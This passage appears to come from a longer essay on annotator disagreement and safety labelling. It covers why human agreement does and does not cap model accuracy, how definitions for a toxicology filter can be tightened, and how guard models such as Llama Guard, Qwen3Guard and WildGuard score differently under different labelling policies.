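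Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compared how often experts match a majority label when the vote was unanimous and when it was close. They used 500 chest X-rays, with reference labels set by the majority of five radiologists. Three other radiologists matched those labels 95 per cent of the time where the five had been unanimous, and 63 per cent of the time where they had split three to two. They model this as a weighted coin toss, in which another expert matches the majority with a probability equal to the majority's share of the vote. They conclude that where that share is 60 per cent, any classifier, human or machine, should be expected to score about 60 per cent.

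When five radiologists split three to two, even the best possible model can do little better than a coin toss at predicting the majority reading. If 60 per cent of all radiologists favour one reading, that reading has the majority in only 60 per cent of three-to-two votes. A model can do much better when the vote is less evenly split. If 80 per cent favour one reading, that reading has the majority in 98 per cent of four-to-one votes. A model that always chose the favoured reading would therefore score 98 per cent on such X-rays, while another radiologist would be expected to score about 80 per cent.

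Elangovan and colleagues also suggest that the model's lead in the simulation by Richie and colleagues could be due to chance, since scores on 100 items with uncertain labels can vary widely. Chance could explain a lead in a single run, but not an average lead of nine points over 100 runs.

Their practical warning is more convincing. When the reference labels are uncertain, a weak model can look as good as an expert. In spotting medical devices on the X-rays, the radiologists scored an F1 of 0.98 and Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.76 where the reference panel was unanimous. Where the panel split three to two, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while Gemini 3 scored 0.75.

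A similar drop appears in labels for online abuse. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained small language models to sort posts as hateful, offensive or normal, with three annotators per post. The models matched the majority label on about 80 per cent of the posts where annotators were unanimous and on 58 per cent or less of the others. Training on the vote shares did not close the gap, and modelling each annotator separately widened it. The coin-toss arithmetic suggests why better training could not have closed the gap completely. If two-thirds of annotators in general favour one of two labels, and the three who label a post split two to one, no model can be expected to match the majority label more than 67 per cent of the time.

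Some researchers still state without qualification that human agreement limits what a model can achieve. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, reports that people labelling the outcomes of scientific questions agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. It states that this number "caps everything", because no judge can be validated against a reference that does not exist. That is a fair point about validation, but low human agreement did not cap the models' agreement in the same study. Two leading models agreed with each other at 0.60, and every model agreed with the expert slightly more than people agreed among themselves.

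### Clear cases and boundary cases

When a definition determines the correct label for a text, human agreement does not limit a model's true accuracy. Errors in the reference labels limit only its measured score, and researchers can remove that limit by rechecking the labels or collecting more of them. When the definition does not determine the label, a model's rate of agreement with a random annotator cannot exceed the share of annotators who choose the most common label, and collecting more votes only makes the estimate of that share more precise.

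A better definition of a category can reduce the number of boundary cases. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their categories, adding explicit rules for what to include, what to exclude and how to treat mixed cases. Agreement among the three human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the annotators. Many of the texts that had divided people were no longer boundary cases under the new instructions.

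Disagreement between people is a useful sign that a text is a boundary case. In the more reliable half of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues studied, models matched a person's label 89 per cent of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66 per cent of the time when they did not. Disagreement isn't proof, though, because people may also disagree when a text is hard and some of them miss the right answer.

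Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical check that uses annotators' later judgments of their own and each other's labels. If everybody has trouble with some texts, the annotators are probably looking for the same answer. If particular people, or pairs of people, consistently differ, they are probably applying different standards. But the check describes a whole dataset. A text that everybody has trouble with may be difficult or may have no answer, so somebody still has to compare it with the definition.

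Most tests of a topic filter will contain both clear texts and boundary cases, which is a reason to report disputed items separately. Suppose 900 texts are clear and 100 are boundary cases that split annotators 60 to 40. If each annotator is right about 95 per cent of the clear texts, with independent mistakes, two annotators will agree on 87 per cent of the whole set. A model that behaved like one more annotator would also score 87 per cent, but it would mislabel 45 of the clear texts. Developers who thought 87 per cent was the highest achievable score would see no reason to fix those errors.

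## Why people disagree: mistakes, unclear definitions and different values

When annotators disagree about a text, a developer has to know why before choosing a remedy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement in labelling for AI safety. Annotators may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. The policy's wording may be ambiguous. Annotators may also hold different values, and so disagree about what is harmful even when they read the policy the same way.

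The remedy for mistakes is better training and quality checks, and the remedy for unclear definitions is to rewrite them. Where values differ, Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberating about how to accommodate the different views. Annotation projects usually take a majority vote, whatever caused the disagreement. A vote can overrule a careless annotator, but it can also hide a bad definition or discard a minority view.

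A label alone isn't enough to tell why an annotator chose it. Suppose three annotators place the captopril page in a restricted toxicology category. The first thought the job was to flag every text containing the word "venom". The second took "toxicology" to include research on venom. The third thinks nobody should publish anything about how toxins work. Training would correct the first annotator's mistake, and a better definition would resolve the second's confusion. Neither would change the third's mind, though that annotator might still agree to apply the company's definition.

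Oesterling and colleagues caution that unclear wording and different values are often hard to separate. They cite a policy that a model should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Clarifying that wording requires deciding whose idea of freedom or equality should count. But a company can clarify its instructions by telling annotators to judge only a model's reply, and not the user's question, without taking sides on what is harmful.

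### Inferring an annotator's rules from labels

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore inferred each annotator's implicit rules from the labels alone. They started with BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and model replies labelled safe or unsafe. GPT-4o listed the words and phrases relevant to safety, and the researchers condensed the list to 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A program recorded which concepts each text contained, usually about ten, without judging whether they were harmful.

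The last step was to fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of the concepts in the text. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if the text contains both of these concepts". Both label a text safe unless its concepts indicate that it is unsafe.

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as annotators, all of them now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen models. Pairs of models disagreed on the labels for 10 to 20 per cent of the BeaverTails samples about drugs and weapons. The dataset came without detailed guidelines, so each model had to supply much of the definition of "unsafe".

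The inferred rules reproduced between 71 and 83 per cent of each model's labels on these texts. Any two models agreed on 80 to 90 per cent, so another model's labels would often have been a better predictor. The rules therefore only roughly describe how an annotator decides, but they can reveal large differences. When the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, the inferred rules showed which instruction it had received.

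### How 123 people judged the same conversations

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The same 123 people rated every conversation, giving 43,050 ratings, and safety experts supplied reference labels. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. The researchers compared the rules they inferred for each rater with those they inferred from the experts' labels.

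Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot had replied safely. They seem to have judged the whole exchange, which Oesterling and colleagues count as a failure to follow the task. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others objected to friendly follow-up questions, which can keep a harmful conversation going. The experts considered both kinds of reply safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so Oesterling and colleagues attribute both disagreements to unclear wording.

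Mistakes, unclear definitions and different values are all plausible reasons for disagreement, but the labels do not always show which one applies. Suppose a user makes a racist remark, the chatbot changes the subject to the weather, and a rater marks the conversation unsafe. The rater may have judged the user's remark by mistake, may have thought the policy required an explicit refusal, or may believe that ignoring racism is itself harmful. Having the rater label a similar conversation in which the chatbot refused outright would help to identify the mistake, but would not help to tell the other two explanations apart. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about, but not why.

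The researchers also compared groups of raters by age, education, gender and ethnicity. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject. Millennials tended to rate this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called that unsafe, while those with less education called it safe. Single conversations are weak evidence of different values, and the researchers do not claim that belonging to a group causes anyone's judgment.

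Most groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that a safety policy covers harms that only some groups see. But the inferred rules can only make a text more likely to count as unsafe. A filter built this way would block whatever any group objected to, even if every other group found it harmless.

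Written comments can reveal more than labels. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 5,372 comments from people who rated AI-generated images for harm. Raters could give bias, sexual content or violence as the reason, but many comments mentioned things outside these categories, such as frightening distortions in a face. For a picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint, 28 raters gave violence as a reason and 4 said the image was not harmful. Several pointed out that the paint looked like blood to anyone who had not read the caption. Much as with DICES, the label depends partly on whether raters judge the image alone or together with the text that produced it.

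Another way to separate mistakes from considered judgments is to ask annotators to review their own labels. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 sentence pairs that four people had labelled, with reasons, and reviewed two months later. On ambiguous pairs, the annotators disagreed with the consensus more often but were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on review, so they seem to have meant what they chose. Stable disagreement does not prove that both sides are right, however. Chew and colleagues note that two annotators may consistently agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

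### Four ways a definition can be unclear

Definitions can be unclear in several ways, which need different fixes. A definition is vague if its boundary is imprecise, as when it covers texts "largely" about poisons. It is ambiguous if it has two distinct readings. Two definitions overlap if the same text fits both, and a definition has a gap if it doesn't address a case that annotators will encounter.

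People can also disagree because the text itself is ambiguous. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity and distinguishes ambiguous material from incomplete instructions, which a designer can fix. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. No category definition can settle which the writer meant, though it can include a rule for what annotators should do when they can't tell.

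Precise definitions do little to help annotators agree if the text lacks the information needed to apply them. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) describe annotators who had to choose the relation between a drug and a disease in a medical sentence. The sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a skin-thickening disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". By definition, a cause had to be sufficient to produce the disease, while a side effect only had to be possible. The sentence did not show which was true, and most experts could not tell either.

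### Three definitions of toxicology

To see what a tighter definition can settle, suppose a company wants to restrict toxicology content and tests its definition on three texts. The first is the captopril page. The second is a parent's question: "My two-year-old has swallowed some of his grandmother's heart tablets. How many would be dangerous, and what should I do?" The third is a pharmacology exam question: "Explain how an overdose of paracetamol damages the liver, and how the antidote works."

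The company begins with a broad definition, "texts about poisons and their effects". The parent's question and the exam question both fit because each concerns a poisoning. They also overlap with first aid and pharmacology, but that does not matter when the filter is used only to decide whether a text belongs to toxicology. The captopril page is harder to classify because it begins with snake venom and ends with a blood-pressure tablet, and the word "about" is too vague to establish how much of the page must concern venom for it to count.

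A filter using the broad definition would block the worried parent's question and the student's exam question, so the company tries a narrower one, "texts mainly about how a toxic substance harms the body". The captopril page now falls outside, because most of it describes how chemists made a medicine. So does the parent's question, because the parent is asking for advice rather than an account of what the tablets do. But people now disagree about the exam question, because "toxic substance" could mean something harmful in ordinary use, which paracetamol is not, or something harmful in a large enough dose, which includes nearly every medicine. Worse, the definition would exclude instructions for extracting venom from a snake, because they need not mention what the venom does to the body.

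The company then rewrites the definition around misuse: "texts that give or request information that would help someone poison a person". This covers the instructions for extracting venom but excludes the captopril page and the exam question, since a poisoner would learn almost nothing useful from either. But it reopens the dispute about the parent's question, because an honest answer to "How many would be dangerous?" would also give a poisoner the dose. The definition has no rule for information that a rescuer and a poisoner both need.

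| Text | Broad definition | Mechanism definition | Misuse definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captopril page | Disputed: vague | Outside | Outside |
| Parent's question | Inside; overlaps with first aid | Outside | Disputed: gap |
| Exam question | Inside; overlaps with pharmacology | Disputed: ambiguous | Outside |

The company could fill the gap by exempting real emergencies, but annotators cannot tell from the question whether there really is a child. It could instead exempt any question that describes an emergency, real or not. Annotators could apply that rule consistently, but a poisoner could exploit it by inventing a child. To choose the wording, the company has to weigh the danger of delaying a parent against the danger of helping a poisoner, and people with different values can disagree about which matters more.

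The revisions were still worth making because people no longer disagree about the captopril page or the exam question. The remaining disagreement is over a specific question that the company can answer openly. Annotators who think its answer is wrong can still apply its rule.

### Written rules and worked examples

A company can also explain a category by showing annotators texts it has already labelled. Majumdar and colleagues compared this approach with written rules by giving models either Bluesky's moderation policy or examples of past decisions. The policy prompt had 177 rules in about 3,000 words. The examples were ten moderated posts for each kind of harm, plus ten safe posts.

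The best model, Gemini 3.5, did about equally well with rules and with examples. On 1,000 random posts, its F1 was 0.60 with rules and 0.59 with examples, a difference that one extra false alarm would explain. But a model can have similar F1 scores with both and still draw the line between safe and unsafe posts in a different place. The open-weight model Gemma 4 caught 67 per cent of the unsafe posts with rules and 92 per cent with examples, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42 to 31 per cent. Most of the other open-weight models did worse with examples than with rules.

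Including examples also made labelling slower and more expensive, largely because many examples contained images that the model had to process each time. Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long, and the cost of labelling roughly tripled for the commercial models, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6.

The comparison between examples and rules was not entirely even. The examples came from Bluesky's own decisions, but the researchers scored the models against their own labels, and they considered about 16 per cent of a sample of Bluesky's moderated posts safe. Some examples may therefore have taught the models to draw the line differently from the researchers. The rules were also imperfect, because Bluesky does not publish the ones its human moderators follow and the researchers instead used those of the company that supplies its automatic labels.

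An earlier experiment, *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), found that decisions based on past cases matched a group's own judgments much more often than decisions based on written guidelines. It involved members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two demographic groups, who rated how toxic posts were. For each new case, a program found similar past cases, and a person or a model marked those close enough to serve as precedents. In four of the five groups, using precedents instead of guidelines raised people's agreement with the group's judgments by 16 to 23 percentage points. For models, the gain was 21 to 33 points.

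These gains appeared only when the chosen precedents determined the decision. People who saw the precedents but were free to decide differently did not improve significantly. Communities also have unwritten norms, which may explain why cases had such an advantage over guidelines there. But binding precedents will reproduce a community's past mistakes along with its norms.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether similar cases help. Chen and Zhang generally got better results by retrieving more of them, whereas Majumdar and colleagues found that models flagged too many posts when the examples closely resembled the new post. The way the examples were chosen probably explains this. Majumdar and colleagues chose the most similar posts only from those Bluesky had moderated. Their safe examples came from a separate collection and were not matched to the new post, so the models saw close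 matches only among moderated posts. Chen and Zhang's past cases included both outcomes, and someone had to reject those that did not apply.

For the toxicology filter, the captopril page labelled "outside" would be a useful example, but annotators could draw different lessons from it. One might label any page on the history of medicine "outside", including a detailed history of poisoning methods. Another might use that label only for pages that end with an approved drug. A rule that gives the reason, such as "this page would not help a poisoner", limits these readings. The example also clarifies the rule by showing that a page can discuss venom without helping a poisoner. A pair of similar texts with different labels, such as the captopril page and instructions for extracting the same venom, would show the boundary more precisely.

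*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that annotators also record which rule they applied to each text, which would help to find faults in the definitions. If two annotators cite different rules for the same text, the rules may overlap or conflict. If they cite the same rule and still disagree, its wording is probably vague or ambiguous. If neither can find a rule that applies, the guidelines have a gap.

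Majumdar and colleagues similarly asked models to cite the policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited similar rules when they gave a post the same label and less similar rules when their labels differed. For adult content, one model often relied on the rules for sexual or drawn material and the other on the rule for pornography. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in the disputed cases, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.27), so the policy's 177 rules still left room for dispute.

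### Whether better rules should end disagreement

Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group that gave their personal opinion agreed on 74 per cent of posts on average (kappa 0.20). The group given a short definition of hate speech did no better (kappa 0.15), but the group given detailed guidelines agreed on 94 per cent (kappa 0.78).

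Guidelines work better for some tasks than for others. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators test the guidelines for seven tasks, collected their questions and revised the wording. Five people then labelled each of 1,500 items per task. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for sorting billing situations into 31 categories, but only 0.45 for sorting general social texts into 15 and 0.39 for a yes-or-no judgment about medical privacy.

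Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to inconsistent readings of the rules. That is not certain, because the trial used only about 50 items per task, and the other 1,450 or so probably contained cases nobody had thought to ask about.

Aroyo and Welty list "Detailed guidelines help" among seven myths about human labelling. They found that more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to make choices they may not believe in. One set of guidelines stated that geographic relations are static, so annotators had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital from a sentence about her leaving it to escape the chaos. Everyone who followed the rule would agree, but their labels would omit a plausible reading of the sentence.

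Aroyo and Welty would instead give simple instructions to many people and keep all their answers. In one experiment, the distribution of answers hardly changed once about 15 people had labelled each sentence. A sentence is probably clear if everyone agrees on its label, but widely varying answers may indicate a problem with the sentence or the categories. They justify this practice by claiming that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely related to consensus. The practice does not need such a strong claim, which would also make it hard to say that a crowd was wrong, for example when it filed "bad apples" under apple trees.

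In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from differences between plausible labels, which she calls "human label variation". She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different views cannot all be right. She objects to reducing several labels to one and to discarding texts that people label differently. She asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels, train models on them, and compare a model's answers with the spread of human answers. She admits that separating errors from real variation remains an open problem.

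Supporters of this view often point out that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites such a finding for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and concludes that noise alone cannot explain the disagreement. Its persistence rules out random slips as the only cause, but not shared mistakes. If 30 per cent of raters misread the instructions and judge the whole conversation instead of the reply, about 30 per cent will still do so after a thousand ratings. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) also warns that variation can come from misinterpretation as well as from valid differences in perspective.

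Röttger and colleagues argue that the right approach depends on what the labels are for. Researchers who want to know what people consider hateful should invite personal opinions and keep the differences between them. A company that wants a model to apply its policy should write the policy down and treat each disagreement as a sign that an annotator or the guidelines need correcting. They think the worst option is to leave the choice unstated, because the labels then represent neither the range of opinion nor any single policy.

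That answers much of Aroyo and Welty's objection for topic filters. A filter has to let a request through or stop it, and annotators who label its training data are applying a policy, not reporting their beliefs. Someone who thinks venom research should be restricted can still recognise that the misuse definition excludes the captopril page. But high agreement shows only that annotators can follow the policy, not that the policy is good. Röttger and colleagues also accept that every set of guidelines will have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment.

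A company can therefore enforce one label and still keep the individual ones for revising its definition. Keeping only the share of votes would lose too much information. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that very different sets of labels can produce the same share. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators put the parent's question in the toxicology category. If the same people also flag every other text that mentions a medicine, they have probably misunderstood the task. If they flag only questions about dangerous doses, the company needs to decide on a rule for them.

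## How far people and guard models agree on safety labels

A harm label depends on both what a text is about and whether it could hurt someone, and people seem to agree less about the harm. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four annotators rated 175 prompts about disability, such as a question about how a blind person can cook an egg. All four had experience of disability, and some had helped design the study's categories of harm. They agreed closely on which kind of disability a prompt concerned (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86) and less closely on how harmful it was on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.63). Their individual median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. They seem to have differed mainly in their thresholds for harm, and labeling a text as safe or unsafe requires such a threshold.

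### Human agreement and the choice of texts

The same annotators then labelled 525 replies to these prompts from three language models as harmful or safe, with two annotators per reply. Average kappa was only 0.31. Both annotators called 67 replies harmful and they disagreed on 143, so when one annotator called a reply harmful, the other agreed just under half the time.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected hard prompts by training three copies of a small classifier and keeping only prompts that the three together gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being harmful. Six students wrote down what each user seemed to want and rated the prompt on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to safe or harmful. Kappa was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled. Removing the easy prompts probably lowered this figure.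 Students could set aside prompts that were too ambiguous to label, and the researchers discarded 11 per cent of the annotations, mostly for such reasons. This probably raised kappa.

In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) report that two experts reached a kappa of 0.71 when they judged Arabic replies to harmful prompts. The researchers picked 1,440 replies so that at least one of three guard models had flagged about half of them. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) gave two linguistics students 500 web sentences, with extra examples on which automatic filters and guard models disagreed. The students reached a kappa of 0.46 when they decided whether to remove each sentence from a model's training data.

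| Study | Texts | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnasser and colleagues | 1,440 Arabic replies, half flagged by a guard | Is the reply unsafe? | 86% | 0.71 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 225 borderline prompts | Is the request harmful? | not given | 0.55 |
| Stranisci and colleagues | 500 web sentences | Should we remove it? | 85% | 0.46 |
| Kim and colleagues | 525 replies about disability | Is the reply harmful? | 73% | 0.31 |

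This table is not a reliable ranking. The Arabic experts and the linguistics students agreed on almost the same share of texts, and the mix of texts alone could account for the gap between their kappas. If two annotators each label 92 per cent of texts correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 85 per cent. Their kappa is 0.70 if 42 per cent of the texts are unsafe, as in the Arabic sample, but only 0.46 if 10 per cent are. The Arabic experts' labels show the same effect. They agreed more often about whether a reply was a refusal (91 per cent) than about whether it was unsafe, yet kappa for refusals was lower, at 0.67.

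The annotators also answered different questions. Ferrao's students had to guess what a user wanted from the prompt alone, while the Arabic experts could read the model's response. The linguistics students weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, so they could vote to keep one they found offensive.

Comparing categories within DisaBench makes more sense, because the annotators and instructions stayed the same. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. It was lowest for replies that pity or glorify disabled people (the pity category, kappa 0.09) and replies that ignore a relevant disability (erasure, 0.18). These figures are uncertain because each rests on about 30 replies. Annotators disagreed most often about denial of human rights and advice about identity, at 33 per cent of replies in each. Pity can have a lower kappa despite fewer disagreements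 if annotators rarely called those replies harmful.

Kim and colleagues argue that disabled people genuinely disagree about what counts as pity or erasure, since they agreed about physical harm under the same instructions. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the instructions may have defined physical harm more clearly than pity or erasure. It is as hard here as it was for other safety labels to tell whether people disagree because the definitions are unclear or because their values differ.

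A fifth person, who had experience of testing AI systems for failures but no experience of disability, settled the 143 disputed replies and labelled 57 of them harmful. This person's casting vote therefore decided 46 per cent of the harmful labels in the final data.

### Agreeing that a text is harmful, and agreeing why

Two people can agree that a reply is unsafe but disagree about which harm it involves. None of the four studies reports how often people pick the same harm when they choose freely from a list.

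In SalamahBench, people checked categories that had already been proposed. Abdelnasser and colleagues collected harmful prompts from existing datasets and converted most of the original categories to a standard list from the ML Commons organisation. A reviewer then checked whether each prompt fitted its category. Prompts that did not fit went into a group called "Others".

Confirming a category is easier than choosing one, just as accepting a plausible subject term is easier than thinking of it. If someone asks how to extract snake venom and poison a person with it, one annotator might label the request "violent crimes" and another "indiscriminate weapons", which includes biological weapons. A reviewer shown either label might well accept it. Two reviewers who agree on every label they are asked to confirm could therefore still disagree when choosing labels themselves.

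The available categories also affect which label a prompt gets. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, supplied provisional labels for one of the datasets and placed some prompts under "politically sensitive topics". The ML Commons list has no such category, and the researchers found that these prompts consistently belonged under defamation. Reviewers could accept the new label without changing their judgment of whether the prompts were harmful.

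### Why guard models disagree with each other

Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models of the same size on more than 300,000 web sentences, many of which mentioned gender or regional origin. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which academic researchers developed, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60. Meta's Llama Guard 3 agreed less with both, at 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

The three guards use different category lists and flagged sentences for different reasons. Among sentences that four simpler filters had all passed, 69 per cent of Llama Guard's unsafe labels concerned intellectual property or privacy. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's unsafe labels fell under "representation and toxicity". Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime, political topics, sexual content and unethical acts.

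Different lists can produce such low agreement even if every model follows its own list perfectly. Suppose two guards label 1,000 texts, each applying its own list without error. Both lists cover 30 of the texts, and each list also covers 50 texts that the other does not. The guards give the same label to 900 texts, but their kappa is only 0.32.

That calculation shows only that different policies could explain the gap. Qwen3Guard's list includes copyright and personal information, so a missing category cannot explain why it flagged so few sentences on those grounds. Its definitions may be narrower than Llama Guard's, or one of the models may have applied its definitions badly. Some labels look like plain errors. For example, Qwen3Guard gave the label "controversial", in the category of unethical acts, to a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The linguistics students would have kept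 91 per cent of the sentences that guards flagged, but this figure overstates the guards' error rate because the students were deciding what to remove from training data, while developers build guards to judge conversations with a model.

SalamahBench gives a stronger reason to doubt that different category lists explain all the disagreement. Qwen3Guard uses its own categories, yet it matched the human experts' final labels far better than Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, which use the same ML Commons categories as the experts. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.69 for Qwen3Guard, 0.22 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.05 for PolyGuard. PolyGuard caught only 7 per cent of the unsafe replies. All the replies were in Arabic, and poor detection of harm in Arabic is a likelier explanation for the low agreement than a difference in policy.

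Qwen3Guard caught 89 per cent of the unsafe replies in this sample, but the way the researchers chose the sample inflates that figure. The experts judged about 9 per cent of the replies it passed to be unsafe. It passed about half of the replies in the sample but 89 per cent of those in the full collection, so it probably missed many more unsafe replies there. Adjusting for this difference lowers the estimated share of unsafe replies it caught to roughly half.

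### One guard, two policies

A guard model can do well on one benchmark and poorly on another because different people wrote the rules for labelling them. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares guard models on several public benchmarks, including Aegis, which has fairly strict labels, and OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which has more permissive ones. The table gives F1 scores for labelling prompts, multiplied by 100.

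| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 69.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard scores 20 points higher than ShieldGemma under one policy and 8 points lower under the other. Ferrao and colleagues found a similar reversal among six guard models. ShieldGemma came first on OpenAI's benchmark and last on WildGuard's own test, where WildGuard tied for first.

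Safety labels differ more between benchmarks for prompts than for replies. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmark designers label a borderline prompt safe because they expect the model to answer it responsibly, while others label it unsafe because they want to block it before the model sees it. Both groups could still agree completely about which replies are harmful.

The Qwen team handled these differences by adding a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Strict mode counts these texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard scored 70.2 on OpenAI's benchmark without the third label and 80.2 with it in loose mode. On Aegis, strict mode raised the score from 86.1 to 90.9.

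The team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some flagged more texts than others, and marked a text as controversial when the models' predictions conflicted. Because this method doesn't compare policies, the label picks out texts near a cutoff. It suits a company that wants a stricter or looser version of the same policy, but is much less useful to one whose policy covers different subjects. For example, a copyright rule may clearly forbid the full lyrics of a song that would otherwise be clearly harmless, yet two models trained on the same labels may never disagree about them.

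The report's headline average for English prompts, 90.0, also uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. With a single mode, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. A company that knows its own policy can reasonably choose a mode, but it has to choose before it sees the results. In SalamahBench, Qwen3Guard labelled 19.8 per cent of replies from the Arabic model Karnak 1 as unsafe in strict mode, but only 9.1 per cent in loose mode.

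### What an average score hides

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on a benchmark separate from the PolyGuard model. To build it, they extracted more than 1,000 rules from the policies of companies, professional bodies and governments. They then had language models write texts that broke each rule and similar texts that complied with it.

Scores varied widely by category. On texts based on Instagram's rules, the guard models' average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech but 0.27 for identity misrepresentation. Llama Guard's average over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.29 in its first version to 0.61 in its fourth, largely because the later versions covered more kinds of harm. Its score for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69, but its score for hate speech fell from 0.78 to 0.73 between the third and fourth versions.

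The differences between subject areas are even larger. Llama Guard 4 scores 0.84 on cybersecurity and 0.05 on rules from the European Union's AI Act, so its average of 0.46 over the benchmark's 12 groups of texts is a poor estimate of how it would do in either area.

A useless guard can also have an average score that looks respectable. Half the benchmark's texts break a rule, so a guard that flagged everything would score 0.67, and one that flagged half the texts at random would score about 0.50. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scores between 0.46 and 0.52 on every group, and only about half its flags are correct. Kang and colleagues conclude that larger guards are not always better, because this version has a higher average than one with eight times as many parameters (0.49 against 0.42). That may be true, but both averages are lower than random flagging would score.

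### Scores under somebody else's policy

Llama Guard 4 scored 0.05 on the AI Act, but Meta did not design its categories around that law, so the score does not show that the guard applies Meta's policy badly. It is still a good reason for a company that has to enforce the law to choose another guard.

A benchmark score measures how well a guard's labels match the benchmark's, and a mismatch can come from the guard's mistakes, faulty reference labels or a difference in policy. In the example of two guards with different lists, a guard that followed its own policy perfectly would get an F1 of 0.38 on a benchmark that used the other guard's list. OpenAI's moderation service for developers flagged only 1 per cent of the replies that DisaBench's annotators considered harmful. Most of those replies involved things like stereotypes or bad advice, which a filter for overt abuse would not be expected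 to catch.

Labellers can disagree even when they use the same policy. Ferrao's students labelled prompts from the WildGuard dataset using WildGuard's category definitions, but disagreed with the original labels on 27.5 per cent of the prompts. Training a classifier on the students' labels instead of the originals raised its average F1 on other data from 0.800 to 0.811, which is modest evidence that the new labels were better.

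Developers can find out why a guard scored badly by having people relabel a sample of its apparent errors under the guard's policy. The errors that remain are probably the guard's, and those that disappear come from the benchmark's policy or its labels. A company choosing a guard should instead label a sample of its own traffic under its own category definitions, with extra examples of rare harms, and score the guard separately on each category.

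## Errors at the edge of a filtered topic

Developers often describe a topic filter with two error rates: the share of restricted requests it misses and the share of permitted requests it flags. Both rates average over easy and hard requests, and nearly all requests are easy, so a filter can have low error rates and still constantly interrupt some users.

### A million requests

Suppose a company filters requests about toxicology and receives a million requests. Of these, 1,000 clearly fit the category definition, 20,000 are boundary cases and 979,000 are clearly outside it. The filter does well on the clear requests and flags half of the boundary cases.

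| Requests | Number | Share caught | Alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly in scope | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 8% |
| Boundary cases | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 87% |
| Clearly outside | 979,000 | 0.05% | about 490 | 4% |

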